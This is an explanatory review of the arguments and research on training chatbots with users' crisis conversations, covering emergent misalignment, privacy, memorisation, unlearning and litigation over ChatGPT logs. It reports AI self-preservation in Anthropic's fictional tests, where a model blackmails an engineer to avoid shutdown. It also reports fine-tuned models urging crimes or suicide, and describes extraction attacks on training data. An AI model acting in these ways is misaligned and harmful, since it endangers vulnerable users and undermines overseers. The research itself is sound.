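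Williams and colleagues found little sign that the effect faded as the vulnerable group shrank. But a commercial chatbot's training includes many other rewards, so their results show what could happen, not how likely it is. The results are a strong reason to exclude users' ratings of crisis conversations from preference training, because those ratings would teach the model which vulnerable users approve of harmful replies. This objection doesn't apply to training on a clinician's answers to the same users.

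### Bad advice that spreads

A model trained on bad replies can also start to behave badly on unrelated topics. In 2025, Betley and colleagues found that when they fine-tuned GPT-4o on insecure code, it gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code. Researchers call this emergent misalignment.

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI produced the same effect with bad advice. They had GPT-4o write 6,000 questions in each of several fields, including health, law and car maintenance, along with correct, obviously wrong and subtly wrong answers. They fine-tuned copies of GPT-4o on each set of answers, then asked the copies 44 questions on many subjects. The copies trained on wrong answers often encouraged crimes or other harmful acts. One trained on bad car maintenance advice suggested that a user who needed money quickly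 rob a bank. The copies trained on correct answers did not behave this way.

Bad medical advice has caused misalignment in other models too. In *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026), a model fine-tuned on such advice gave misaligned answers 26.8% of the time on prompts outside medicine. *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026) notes that harmless versions of the same datasets do not produce comparable misalignment, so further training alone does not cause the problem.

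Wang and colleagues suggest that a model learns to imitate many kinds of character during pretraining, including malicious ones. If developers then train it on bad advice, it can fit the new examples by writing more like a character who would give such advice, and that character behaves badly in other ways too. As evidence, they found a pattern of activity inside GPT-4o that they called a "toxic persona". Strengthening the pattern made the original model misbehave, and suppressing it in the models trained on bad advice improved their behaviour.

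When Wang's team mixed correct answers with subtly wrong ones, 25% wrong answers were enough to cause misalignment in models trained on health data, compared with 75% for code data. Some of the chatbot replies that Moore and colleagues studied encouraged self-harm, so a company that trained a model on its chatbot's old replies to people in crisis might worry about broader misalignment as well as the model repeating those replies.

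But the researchers who produced emergent misalignment used data built to be harmful, whereas most poor replies in a crisis log are likely to be flattering or unhelpful, not deliberately wrong. Wang and colleagues also tried material containing real human mistakes, including incorrect maths answers and code with security flaws. The effect was small and inconsistent, appeared mainly in models that had become incoherent, and was probably a different phenomenon from emergent misalignment. The toxic persona pattern was barely active.

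Even this comparison is imperfect, because the replies in a crisis log were written by a chatbot, not a person. No one knows whether training on thousands of flattering replies to people with delusions would cause emergent misalignment, a narrower tendency to agree with users, or neither.

In one of OpenAI's experiments, an internal version of GPT-4o without safety training sometimes recommended suicide to users who had not mentioned it. Fine-tuning the model on harmless material written by people made this more common. Data can apparently strengthen an existing fault without containing any examples of it, so a developer cannot rule out harm just by reading the training conversations.

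The damage can be easy to undo once a company notices it. After OpenAI made a copy of GPT-4o misaligned by training it on insecure code, training it on 120 examples of secure code removed almost all of the misalignment. Using the same number of correct health answers instead reduced the misalignment to 0.5%.

### Harmful text in pretraining

If developers added crisis conversations to pretraining, the model might write more like someone in despair. But it might also get better at recognising despair, and several studies suggest that a model is easier to steer away from writing a kind of harmful text if it can recognise it.

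*When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested this with text from 4chan, an anonymous forum known for abusive posts. The researchers pretrained versions of a small model, Olmo-1B, on the same clean web text and added different amounts of 4chan text, from none to 25% of the total. The more 4chan text they added, the more toxic the model's writing became. But the model also got better at detecting toxic text, and the researchers could identify toxicity more clearly in its internal activity.

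They then reduced the toxicity by adjusting this activity as the model wrote. Models trained on a moderate amount of 4chan data became less toxic than the model trained on none, but too much of it removed the benefit. Li and colleagues suggest that a model trained on too few examples doesn't represent toxicity separately from unrelated ideas, so developers can't suppress it without damaging the others.

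Other studies of filtering have had mixed results. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) cites several studies with results similar to Li's, but its own experiments removed knowledge of a subject, such as medicine, rather than abusive language. Removing individual words and word fragments made it easier to teach the model to refuse questions on the subject, while removing whole documents made it harder. *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (2026) tested measures such as filtering and rewriting unsafe text, and found that they generally worked best when introduced at or near the start of pretraining.

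The comparison with 4chan is imperfect. Developers want a model to stop producing abuse, but they don't want it to suppress the language of suicidal people, which it must understand to reply well. Li's study suggests that leaving out all discussion of suicide would be a mistake, but not that developers need private conversations. A great deal of public writing about distress already exists, including the Reddit posts that Chandra and colleagues used.

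Better recognition may also help users less than it seems to. In *CRADLE Bench* (2025), researchers fine-tuned three models to identify mental health crises. The share of cases the models labeled entirely correctly rose by only 1.7 to 5.7 percentage points, and one model found fewer of the correct labels overall.

Recognising a crisis also doesn't guarantee a good reply. *DistressBench* (2026) tested 25 leading models on 718 conversations about suicide and self-harm. Clinicians wrote the users' messages and listed what a good reply should do in each case. The best model met 88.4% of these criteria and the median model 71.4%, while replies by clinicians met 98.7%. In 35.3% of cases where a model fully recognised the crisis, it still missed at least one necessary step in directing the person to help. The median model met only 46.0% of the criteria for calming the situation.

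### Teaching reasons and clinical skill

Anthropic's experiments on another kind of bad behaviour suggest that conversations closely resembling the ones a model will handle are not the best training data. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes attempts to stop Claude from misbehaving in fictional tests, such as one in which a model can avoid being shut down by blackmailing an engineer.

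The researchers began with training data that closely resembled the tests. About 10,000 examples in which Claude resisted a similar temptation reduced misbehaviour only from 22% to 15%. The rate fell to about 3% when Claude's replies also explained the ethical reasons for its choice, and to about 1% when the researchers used more data, roughly 85 million tokens (words or parts of words).

They then trained Claude on conversations in which the user, rather than Claude, faced an ethical dilemma and asked for advice. Three million tokens of this advice worked as well as the 85 million tokens of test-like examples, and the gains carried over better to a separate, broader audit of Claude's behaviour. Kutasov and colleagues report that training on test-like examples improved the test score without reducing misbehaviour on such audits.

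The quality of the replies made the biggest difference. Claude had rewritten each draft answer to fit Anthropic's statement of the values it wants Claude to have. Without the rewriting, the misbehaviour rate was 19%.

For crisis conversations, this suggests that a company may gain more by improving the replies than by collecting more users' messages. It also suggests that a company could train on crisis logs, test the model on similar logs and see a large improvement that disappears when someone describes a crisis in an unfamiliar way. But blackmail and suicidal despair are very different problems. Claude could learn general principles from invented dilemmas, whereas a chatbot may need real examples to notice when a person is hiding how bad things are. Anthropic used only AI-written conversations, so the study did not compare them with real ones.

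Huang, Chbeir and colleagues (2026), in *TherapyGym*, came closer to mental health care, also without real users' logs. They trained a small model on conversations with simulated patients, and a language model scored each complete conversation with a scale that clinical supervisors use to assess cognitive behavioural therapists. The reward was:

reward = sum of nine skill scores − 0.1 × number of safety failures

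After training, the average skill score human raters gave the model rose from 0.15 to 0.57, on a scale from 0 to 1, and the rate of safety failures fell from 0.38 to 0.20. Safety failures included giving medical opinions, recommending medication, and failing to address a crisis, abuse or serious trouble with daily life.

These are large gains for a model that was given no real conversations during this training. The remaining failures are serious, and the reward may help explain them. The original scale runs from 0 to 6, so moving up one point on a single skill adds about 0.17 to the reward, while ignoring a suicidal crisis subtracts only 0.1. The model could therefore get a higher reward by setting homework slightly better than by responding to the crisis. Using a clinical scale makes the choice of reward visible, and clinicians can argue about the numbers in a way they can't with millions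 of thumbs-up ratings, but it doesn't ensure that the choice is right.

### The missing experiment

No published experiment appears to have trained a chatbot on real crisis conversations and had clinicians judge the quality of its replies. CARE used real conversations but relied on automated measures. TherapyGym used human ratings, but its patients were simulated. A study that combined real conversations with human ratings could settle much of the argument about whether companies need this data.

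The researchers would start with crisis conversations that people had agreed to donate after the crisis had passed. They would train five copies of one model on equal numbers of conversations:

| Users' messages | What the model learns from | What it would help to show |
|---|---|---|
| Real | Clinicians' replies | Whether real messages help |
| Written by clinicians | Clinicians' replies | Whether experts can replace real users |
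| Written by AI | Clinicians' replies | Whether synthetic messages are good enough |
| Real | The chatbot's original replies | How much harm simple copying does |
| Real | Users' own ratings | Whether user feedback favours harmful agreement |

Clinicians would then judge the replies without knowing which copy had written them. If 70% of replies were acceptable from the copy trained on clinicians' invented messages, and 75% from the copy trained on real messages, the test would need about 1,250 independent replies from each copy to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level.

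*DistressBench* could supply some of the test conversations, but clinicians wrote the user messages in it, which might favour the copy of the model trained on similar ones. The researchers would therefore also need real conversations from a different service. They would have to report results separately for people with delusions and people who depend heavily on the chatbot, because an average could hide the kind of targeting that Williams and colleagues found. Asking each copy unrelated questions would show whether bad behaviour had spread to other topics.

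Copies of the model trained on old replies or on users' ratings should never talk to anyone in crisis, so clinicians would have to judge the written replies without seeing how they affected people. The most important comparison, between training on real messages and training on invented ones, would still be safe to make. If real messages gave no clear advantage, companies would lose their best reason for using crisis conversations without consent. A large advantage would have come from donated conversations, so companies would have to explain why they couldn't ask for more of them.

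## Whether disclosures can be anonymised or removed after training

Suppose the woman who deleted her chat had mentioned that she works nights as a nurse in a small town, that her brother drowned last summer, and that she has thought about suicide ever since. OpenAI's software masks her name and email address before training, but a contractor who grew up in the same town might still recognise her. A model could guess her age or income from the chat, although she gave neither. A chatbot trained on the chat might also repeat some of her sentences to a stranger.

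Supporters of training say that de-identification makes the risk to users small, and opponents say that it fails. Each side could be right about a different risk. Masking names makes the nurse harder to recognise, though not impossible, but does little to prevent guesses about her age or income. The chance that a model repeats her sentences depends mostly on how the company trains it.

### Recognising the person in a log

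*Towards Privacy-aware Mental Health AI Models* (2025) makes an optimistic case that developers can deal with privacy concerns by removing names, addresses and dates from therapy transcripts, or by generating synthetic data from them. Similarly, under HIPAA's "Safe Harbor" standard, a clinic can treat a record as de-identified if it removes 18 kinds of identifier, including names, phone numbers and email addresses, and does not know of any way the remaining information could identify the patient.

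The details that remain after names are removed can often still identify a person. *Institution-Specific LLM Prompting Recovers PHI That De-identification Systems and Their Gold Standards* (2026) gives the example of a child with cancer who could be identified from the combination of a rare diagnosis, a treatment date and the name of a specialist hospital. The problem is worse in psychiatry, because the life events that identify a patient are often part of the illness, and removing them would leave it unexplained.

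Lim and Kim (2026), in *Anonpsy*, tried changing the details of a patient's story while keeping the diagnosis. Their software turns a case history into a network of symptoms, treatments and events, linked by time and cause. It then alters ages, circumstances and test results within limits that keep the diagnosis valid, and an AI model writes a new history from the altered network. For ten cases, five psychiatrists compared these histories with versions the same model had rewritten without the network. They rated the risk of recognition from 1 to 5, where 3 meant an insider could plausibly identify the patient. The versions made without the network averaged 2.80, and those made with it averaged 1.54. In a separate test, the psychiatrists' diagnoses were about as accurate for both versions as for the originals.

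The psychiatrists rated textbook cases and did not try to identify real patients. Two of them still gave one network version a 3 because the patient had Lyme disease, a diagnosis rare enough in psychiatry to stand out. A company that used this method on chats would also lose the users' own wording.

Until recently, a stranger would have needed hours of searching to identify the author of an anonymous text. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents web access and summaries of posts by 338 users of the technology forum Hacker News, with names and personal links removed. The agents identified 226 users correctly and 25 wrongly, and gave no answer for the rest. Each search cost between $1 and $4. These users were easier to identify than most because all had linked their accounts to their LinkedIn profiles.

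Wen and Li (2026), in *AgentDoxx*, tested whether masking names would stop such searches. They built 822 synthetic interviews about work from public details of real people and prompted models to name the person behind each one. They then tested several defences on 143 interviews where at least one model had already identified the person. Masking names, places and organisations reduced the average success rate only from 75.1% to 62.0%. Replacing personal details with plausible false ones reduced it to 34.2%, although some models treated the resulting contradictions as transcription errors.

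Wen and Li also searched for the people behind 1,250 real interviews that Anthropic had published in redacted form. After checking their matches, they kept 43 (3.4%), but could not confirm them against the participants' names. This rate is probably a better guide to how often a stranger could identify an ordinary person from a redacted text. The rate might be even lower for crisis conversations, because few people describe their suicidal thoughts on a public web page.

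People who already know the user pose a greater danger. The nurse's colleagues, her former husband and many people in her town know about her brother, so they could recognise her without searching the web. The same problem arises when lawyers receive de-identified logs, as in the copyright litigation against OpenAI.

### What a model can infer from one conversation

Wang, Keedy and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Personal Information Exposure in Mental Health-Related Conversations with LLMs*, measured how much a model can work out about a user from a single chat. They took 240 profiles from a US national health survey, with equal numbers of people in low, moderate and serious distress. Claude Sonnet 4.6 played each person, with instructions to keep personal information private by default. GPT-5.4 played a supportive chatbot that could not see the profile. GPT-5.4 then read each finished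 chat and tried to infer 21 facts about the user, with up to three guesses for each.

On average it found enough evidence to guess nine of the 21 facts. Its first guess was right 76.5% of the time, and one of its three guesses was right 94.3% of the time. A typical chat therefore exposed about a third of the profile counting only first guesses, and 41% counting all three. Exposure was almost the same at every level of distress.

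The table shows some of the facts. Its last column comes from transcripts of real counselling sessions, which Wang and colleagues used for comparison. They had no profiles for those clients, so they could count the model's guesses but not check them.

| Fact about the user | Synthetic chats in which the model made a guess | First guess correct | Real sessions in which the model made a guess |
|---|---|---|---|
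| Mental health conditions | 97.5% | 94.9% | 57.5% |
| Currently receiving counselling | 94.2% | 88.9% | 87.7% |
| Level of distress (low, moderate or serious) | 95.8% | 64.8% | 48.1% |
| Age | 47.1% | 86.7% | 87.7% |
| Sex | 25.4% | 100% | 85.8% |
| Marital status | 44.6% | 93.5% | 56.1% |
| Occupation | 45.0% | 64.8% | 25.9% |

The model correctly inferred at least one sensitive fact about the user's mental health in 239 of the 240 chats, but this was easy to do. People seeking mental health support can be expected to have a mental health problem, and three guesses at a user's distress level will always include the right one when there are only three levels. Ordinary details such as age and sex are more worrying because they help a reader recognise someone, and the real sessions revealed these two far more often than the synthetic chats did.

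In the worst case, the model correctly inferred 15 of the 21 facts. The user was a married 43-year-old woman with a master's degree who treated patients in a hospital, lived with her child, and had an anxiety disorder and depression. She had received counselling in the past year but had stopped. These details might be enough for a colleague to identify her.

Wang and colleagues conclude that removing explicit identifiers does not make such a conversation private. This is a reasonable inference, but they did not repeat the test on chats with the identifiers removed, so the study cannot show how much exposure would remain. Most of it probably would, because none of the 21 facts is a name, phone number or email address, which are the examples OpenAI gives of what its filter masks.

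Inferring unstated details from a chat does the most harm when the reader already knows whose chat it is. An employer who obtained the nurse's log in a lawsuit could infer things about her that she never typed. If the log didn't include her name and nobody recognised her, a reader could make the same guesses but wouldn't know whom they were about.

### When a model repeats its training text

Cooper (2026), in *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright*, distinguishes memorisation from extraction, which people often confuse. Memorisation means that a model has stored a piece of its training text in some form in its parameters. Extraction means getting the model to reproduce that text. A model may have memorised text that nobody has extracted.

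To test for extraction, researchers usually give a model the start of a training passage and check whether it continues with the rest, word for word. A match usually has to be at least 50 tokens long, or about 37 words, because a shorter one may be coincidence. A phone number or a diagnosis is much shorter, so researchers who study private data often plant made-up secrets in the training text and compare them with similar secrets they left out.

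Early attacks showed that training text could be extracted from language models. *Characterizing Memorization in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) describes work published in 2021 in which Nicholas Carlini and colleagues extracted hundreds of passages, some rare and sensitive, from GPT-2, an early OpenAI model. In 2023 another group got ChatGPT to output training text by asking it to repeat one word endlessly. Companies have since trained their chatbots to refuse such requests, but *Extracting books from production language models* (2026) reports that extraction from commercial models remains a risk. Cooper and colleagues extracted an entire Harry Potter book of more than 300 pages from Llama 3.1 70B, an open model from Meta.

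A famous book is a poor stand-in for a private chat because copies and quotations of the book appear all over the web. Each time a passage appears in training, the parameters shift slightly towards reproducing it. If the passage appears only once, training on other text soon shifts them elsewhere, but the effects of many repetitions add up.

Noor, Lyu and Jiang (2026), in *Frequency-Conditioned Privacy Auditing of Fine-Tuned Language Models*, measured this with email addresses and phone numbers. They fine-tuned small models on 75,000 ordinary examples plus the planted secrets, then gave each model the text that came just before a secret. In one test they used the same 50 secrets at different frequencies with Google's Gemma 2 model:

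| Times each secret appeared in the data | Secrets the model reproduced |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0% |
| 5 | 36% |
| 10 | 90% |
| 20 | 95% |
| 50 | 98% |

The newer Gemma 3 reproduced almost none of the secrets repeated ten times, but 61.7% of those repeated 50 times. A user might conclude from this that a story she told once is safe.

Al Sahili, Chehab and Tajeddine (2025) found in *On the Effectiveness of Membership Inference in Targeted Data Extraction* that, after fine-tuning, Llama 3.2 1B reproduced 33.5% of phone numbers that had appeared only once, and a small Qwen model reproduced 44.8%. Noor and colleagues had tested the same Llama model and extracted very little of the information that appeared only a few times. The difference must come from the data, the training or the test, so a company would need to test its own model before assuming that a single appearance is harmless.

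A chat may also appear more often in training than its author would guess:

- Developers often go through fine-tuning data several times. A secret that appeared once in Noor's data still passed through the model three times.
- Some developers split a conversation into one training example per turn, each with the earlier turns attached. *Extracting Training Dialogue Data from Large Language Model based Task Bots* (2026) found that this repetition increased memorisation in chatbots that handle tasks for users.
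- Someone in distress may tell the same story night after night. Software can remove identical copies from a dataset, but it may not recognise ten tellings of one story in different words.

Fine-tuning usually targets only the chatbot's replies, which also reduces the risk. The nurse's own sentences would be less exposed than the facts she disclosed, which the chatbot might repeat in a sympathetic reply. The attacker in these tests also knew the words that came just before the secret. A stranger would not know how the nurse began her message, though someone close to her might guess.

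Both fine-tuning experiments used models with at most about two billion parameters. Memorisation tends to increase with size, and commercial chatbots are probably far larger. But they also learn from much more text and are trained not to recite it. No published study appears to have tried to extract users' crisis conversations from a chatbot whose maker had trained on them.

### Training with a mathematical guarantee

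Differential privacy limits how much any one record can affect a trained model. Imagine two datasets, D and D′, that are identical except that D includes one extra record. A training method M is differentially private if, for every set S of possible trained models,

P(M(D) ∈ S) ≤ e^ε × P(M(D′) ∈ S) + δ

and the same holds with D and D′ swapped. The smaller ε (epsilon) is, the less difference the record can make. δ (delta) is a small allowance for the guarantee to fail.

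The developer calculates how each training example would change the model, shrinks any change above a fixed size, and adds random noise to the total. Shrinking the changes without adding noise is unreliable. When Noor and colleagues tried it, their Llama model reproduced fewer secrets when they were repeated ten times, but all of them when they were repeated 50 times. With noise added, at ε = 5, they extracted no secrets in 9,600 attempts across four models.

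Suppose someone thinks there is a 1% chance that the nurse's chat was in the training data, or odds of 1 to 99. If ε = 2, studying the finished model can multiply those odds by at most e², or about 7.4. Ignoring the tiny δ, their estimate can therefore rise to at most about 6.9%.

This holds only if the guarantee covers everything she contributed. If it covers each record separately and she contributed k of them, the limit for all of them together is k × ε:

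| Records from one user | Combined ε | Most the odds can multiply | Highest a 1% suspicion can reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 7.4 | 6.9% |
| 2 | 4 | 55 | 36% |
| 3 | 6 | 403 | 80% |
| 5 | 10 | 22,000 | 99.6% |

These are ceilings, and the real leak is usually much smaller. But a guarantee that allows near-certainty promises the user almost nothing.

Google used differential privacy throughout the pretraining of VaultGemma, a one-billion-parameter model, with ε of at most 2. *VaultGemma* (2025) reports that the guarantee covers a sequence of 1,024 tokens, or roughly 750 words. Google trained the model on web pages, code and science articles, but if a company used the same method on chats, a conversation of 3,800 words would take up about five sequences and belong in the last row of the table. Google also sampled some documents up to seven times and counted each copy separately. A company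 could instead treat all of a user's text as one record and limit how much each user contributes, but it would need more noise or more users to get the same guarantee.

When Google tested about a million samples of VaultGemma's training text, it detected no memorisation, whereas every earlier Gemma model had shown some. However, VaultGemma is much weaker than the similar-sized Gemma 3. On TriviaQA, a test of general knowledge, it scored 11.2%, compared with 39.8% for Gemma 3 and 6.0% for GPT-2, which came out in 2019. On a set of easy science questions, it scored 51.8%, about the same as GPT-2, while Gemma 3 scored 71.3%.

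Private fine-tuning also reduces accuracy. At ε = 5, Gemma 2's score on a test of whether one sentence follows from another fell from 86.5% to 73.8%, and Llama's fell from 78.8% to 47.4%. In *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*, Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a model on Wikipedia articles and had it write about the same topics. For articles about AI, 37.7% of its claims were accurate without differential privacy, 33.8% at ε = 16 and 31.6% at ε = 8. The private models made things up where they had failed to learn the facts, instead of leaving them out, which would be a serious fault in a chatbot advising someone about medication or where to get help.

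Ramesh and colleagues also found that a privately trained model learns a fact only if it recurs several times. This weakens one of the better arguments for using real crisis logs, that they contain unusual cases a clinician would not think to invent. A model trained with strong differential privacy could learn how people commonly describe despair, but it would learn little from a single user's delusion. For common patterns, invented or donated conversations might work nearly as well as real logs.

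A company would also need to apply the protection when it trains the model on the chats. VaultGemma was pretrained privately, but when Noor and colleagues fine-tuned it without the protection, it reproduced 45.8% of secrets that appeared 50 times in the fine-tuning data. Private fine-tuning also does not erase what a model has already memorised.

### Deleting a chat after training

OpenAI can delete the nurse's chat log because it is a file, but a model trained on the chat contains no equivalent file. During training, each conversation slightly changes an enormous number of parameters, which other conversations then change again. Google's researchers say that a model does not contain a copy of its training text but can in some cases generate it, while Cooper describes memorised text as stored in the parameters. Under either description, deleting the log does not change the model.

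The only sure way to remove the chat's influence is to retrain the model without it, which is far too expensive to do for every request. A company can more easily leave deleted chats out of its next model, as long as it can find them. OpenAI disconnects chats from accounts before training. This helps to hide the nurse's identity, but it makes her request harder to honour because it may be impossible to tell later which chat was hers.

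Machine unlearning tries to remove the influence of particular text from a model without retraining it from scratch. In one simple method, developers reverse ordinary fine-tuning by adjusting the model's parameters to make it worse at predicting the unwanted text, while continuing to train it on other text to preserve its abilities.

In 2024 Shi and colleagues tested eight unlearning methods on news articles and Harry Potter books, using a benchmark called MUSE. Most methods reduced recitation of the text, but they often damaged the model's general abilities and worked poorly when removal requests came one after another. This matters because a chatbot company could receive thousands of such requests a day. All but one method also left strong signs that the text had been in the training data. For example, a model may assign a passage a much lower probability than similar passages that were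 never in its training data, which suggests that the passage was deliberately removed.

Text may remain in a model after unlearning. Zhang and colleagues (2024) tested unlearning methods that try to preserve a model's usefulness and found that models kept an average of 21% of the knowledge they were supposed to lose. That figure rose to 83% when the researchers stored the parameters at lower precision, a routine way to make a model cheaper to run. Deeb and Roger (2024) retrained models on some of the facts they had apparently unlearned, and accuracy on the other unlearned facts returned to 88% of its original level.

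Newer methods may do better, and none of these tests used private chats. But the tests show why a chatbot's failure to answer questions about a conversation doesn't prove that the company has removed it. Similarly, Cooper notes that fine-tuning an ordinary model can bring out memorised text that it would not normally produce.

### When regulators order a company to delete the model

The FTC has sometimes ordered a company to delete everything it built with improperly obtained data, which avoids the problem of removing one person's data. In 2021 the FTC settled a case against Everalbum, the maker of a photo storage app. According to the FTC, Everalbum had misled users about facial recognition and kept the photos of people who had deactivated their accounts, despite promising to delete them. Under the settlement, Everalbum had to delete those photos and any facial recognition models it had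 developed with users' photos or videos.

In 2022 WW International, formerly Weight Watchers, agreed to destroy algorithms derived from data that its weight-loss app had collected from children without their parents' permission. In 2023 the FTC acted against Ring, Amazon's home camera company, whose staff and contractors could watch customers' private videos. Ring had to delete models and algorithms derived from videos it had reviewed unlawfully.

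Another 2023 case, about Amazon's voice assistant Alexa, is closer to the nurse's. The government alleged that Amazon had kept children's voice recordings indefinitely and failed to honour parents' requests to delete them. Amazon paid $25 million, and the order barred it from creating or improving its products with voice recordings that people had asked it to delete.

These companies had broken a promise or a specific law. A chatbot company would be most at risk of such an order if it trained on chats that a user's opt-out should have excluded, or if it falsely told users that deletion removed their words from its models.

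Deleting a general-purpose chatbot would also be far more drastic than deleting a facial recognition model. Millions of people might lose a service they rely on, some of them for support in a crisis, because of chats that made up a tiny part of the training data. The FTC could instead require the company to remove the chats from its datasets and leave them out of future models, but the existing model would stay in use.

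The European Data Protection Board said in a December 2024 opinion that regulators can order a company to erase unlawfully processed data or, where a lesser measure would not be enough, the model itself. Under the opinion, a company can call a model trained on personal data anonymous only if it shows that the chance of anyone extracting personal data from it is insignificant.

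## Litigation holds and the demand for ChatGPT logs

A court can order a company to keep data that users have asked it to delete. In 2025 a federal court in New York gave OpenAI such an order in a copyright case unrelated to mental health. The court later ordered the company to hand over 20 million conversations to the news publishers suing it, and then 88 million more.

### Why a lawsuit can override a deletion

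In the United States, a company must stop destroying possible evidence once someone sues it, or once it should know that the material may matter in a future lawsuit. The duty applies even without a court order. The News Plaintiffs (2026), a group of publishers led by The New York Times, cite earlier rulings that require the company to then suspend routine deletion and put a litigation hold in place. If the company loses digital evidence it should have kept, a judge can order measures to repair the damage to the other side. If it meant to deprive the other side of the evidence, the judge can tell the jury to assume the evidence was unfavourable to the company.

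Without the duty to preserve relevant records, a company could let its normal deletion schedule destroy evidence against it. A user who deletes a chat asks the company to destroy its copy, but she cannot release the company from a duty it owes to someone else. OpenAI's 30-day deletion rule has an exception for such duties.

A hold usually covers a fairly small set of material, such as the emails of employees involved in a dispute. In the OpenAI case, nobody knew which of billions of conversations contained text from the publishers' articles, so the publishers asked the company to keep them all.

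### The order to keep deleted chats

The Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023. It said the companies had copied millions of its articles to build ChatGPT, and that the chatbot sometimes reproduced them for users. The Times and other publishers wanted chat logs to measure how often this happened.

In January 2025 the publishers asked Magistrate Judge Ona Wang, who handles disputes over evidence in the case, to make OpenAI preserve all its logs. She refused, but asked whether OpenAI could separate or anonymise the chats users had asked it to delete. By May she still had no clear answer, and the publishers had given her figures suggesting that OpenAI was deleting a significant number of conversations. In her *Order* (2025) of 13 May, Wang told OpenAI to keep and set aside all the log data it would otherwise delete from then on, including chats that users had deleted and data that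 privacy laws might require the company to erase.

OpenAI asked Wang to reconsider, saying it already kept tens of billions of conversations, so the deleted ones would add little. She refused in a second *Order* (2025), three days after the first, because the deleted chats might differ from the rest. She had earlier given the example of a user who uses ChatGPT to get around the Times's paywall, hears about the lawsuit and deletes the evidence.

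Wang had good reason to worry about this in a copyright case. But people also delete chats because they are private or embarrassing, and OpenAI was already keeping the chats that nobody had deleted. The order therefore most affected people who had tried to delete chats, probably including some who had described a crisis.

By the end of June, Wang had turned down two users, a business and an individual, who asked to join the case to challenge the order. The individual argued that the order amounted to mass surveillance and asked her to at least exempt chats about medical, legal, financial and personal matters. Wang replied that making a private company keep its own data for a lawsuit was not surveillance. An exemption for medical chats would have protected many crisis conversations, but OpenAI would have had to sort deleted chats by subject to apply it.

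At a hearing on 27 May, Wang confirmed that the order did not cover ChatGPT Enterprise, a plan for businesses. *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands* (Lightcap, 2025) also lists as exempt ChatGPT Edu, the version for universities, and business customers whose messages OpenAI never stores. The order covered the Free, Plus, Pro and Team plans, along with most developers who use OpenAI's models in their own software. It therefore applied to a student who described a crisis through her own account, but not if she used her university's account.

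On 3 June OpenAI (2025) asked District Judge Sidney Stein, who presides over the case, to set the order aside. He heard the objection on 26 June and left the order in place. OpenAI's duty to keep newly deleted chats ended on 26 September 2025, and Wang formally lifted it on 9 October. According to the software developer and blogger Simon Willison (2025), the logs OpenAI had already saved remained accessible for the case, and the company still had to keep data from accounts that the Times had flagged.

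### What the hold meant for one deleted chat

Suppose the woman who described a suicidal crisis on her free account did so in June 2025 and deleted the chat the next morning. OpenAI would normally have erased its copy by the end of July, but under the hold it had to keep that copy in a separate system.

The copy might still exist. In October 2025 OpenAI said it was storing a limited set of user data from April to September because the Times was still demanding it. That period probably starts before Wang's order because chats that users deleted in mid-April were still within the 30-day window on 13 May. OpenAI no longer had to keep conversations from the European Economic Area, Switzerland or the United Kingdom, but it gave no date for deleting the others.

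According to OpenAI, the company could use the held data only to meet its legal obligations, so the hold did not put her chat into training. Only a small legal and security team could open the data, and the hold did not make her chat public or send it to the Times.

But a valid search warrant also creates a legal obligation. If police had investigated the woman in August 2025, they might have been able to get a chat that would already have been deleted if not for the copyright case.

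In their July 2026 motion, the publishers allege that OpenAI considered how to comply with the hold, decided it would be difficult, and went on deleting logs. OpenAI says the allegations are false, and Wang noted three days after her first order that the company had begun to comply. The woman cannot tell whether her chat was deleted, but if the publishers are right, some users got the deletion they had asked for because OpenAI disobeyed a court.

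### From keeping chats to handing them over

The court dealt separately with preserving chats, which means the company keeps them, and producing them, which means the company gives the other side access and so exposes users to new readers. The two issues largely involved different conversations.

OpenAI compresses old logs and stores them offline, where it can see little beyond details such as a conversation's date. It told the court that it could not search the full collection without decompressing it first, so the two sides negotiated over a sample. In May 2025 the publishers proposed a sample of more than 1.4 billion conversations. OpenAI offered 20 million, and the publishers asked for 120 million before accepting 20 million as a first step.

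According to OpenAI's *Fighting the New York Times’ invasion of user privacy* (2025), the sample was drawn at random from consumer chats from December 2022 to November 2024 and excluded business customers' chats. The chat that the woman deleted in June 2025 therefore could not have been in the sample.

In October 2025 the publishers wanted all 20 million conversations, but OpenAI wanted to search the sample and produce only those related to the publishers' work. In November Wang ordered OpenAI to remove identifying details and produce the whole sample. In December she refused to reconsider, asking why OpenAI had spent time and money de-identifying all 20 million conversations if it had never meant to produce them.

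OpenAI appealed to Stein but had to comply while it waited. On 15 December it produced a version of the logs in which an AI tool had made more than 19 billion redactions, roughly a thousand per conversation. At a hearing in January, Wang called the data unusable. The publishers received a version with fewer redactions on 22 January.

Stein had affirmed Wang's orders on 5 January. The appeal could have limited what the publishers did next, but it came too late to prevent the first disclosure.

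### Whether the publishers needed all 20 million

In its objection to Stein, OpenAI (2025) said that more than 99.99% of the conversations had nothing to do with the case. It based this on the publishers' estimate that 0.001% to 0.006% of ChatGPT conversations were likely to be relevant to their requests. In a sample of 20 million, that is 200 to 1,200 conversations.

Discovery rules limit each side to material that is relevant and proportional to the needs of the case. OpenAI argued that a search for the publishers' content would meet those needs without exposing millions of other people. It also pointed out that the publishers' formal requests had asked only for logs related to their content.

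OpenAI's closest precedent was *Nichols v. Noom*, in which customers suing a weight-loss company wanted chat logs from its automated coach, where users discussed subjects such as their anxieties about food. The judge ordered a keyword search and refused to give the plaintiffs the irrelevant chats of about 2,500 other users. OpenAI also cited *SEC v. Rajaratnam*, in which an appeals court blocked the disclosure of thousands of wiretapped conversations because the trial judge had not limited it to the relevant ones.

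OpenAI added that de-identification does not guarantee anonymity, which agrees with the research on recognising people from redacted text. It cited AOL's 2006 release of search queries from about 650,000 users, which two Times reporters used to identify one of them. In a letter to Wang, quoted by Willison, the company compared the publishers' demand to letting someone who sues Google search the emails of tens of millions of Gmail users.

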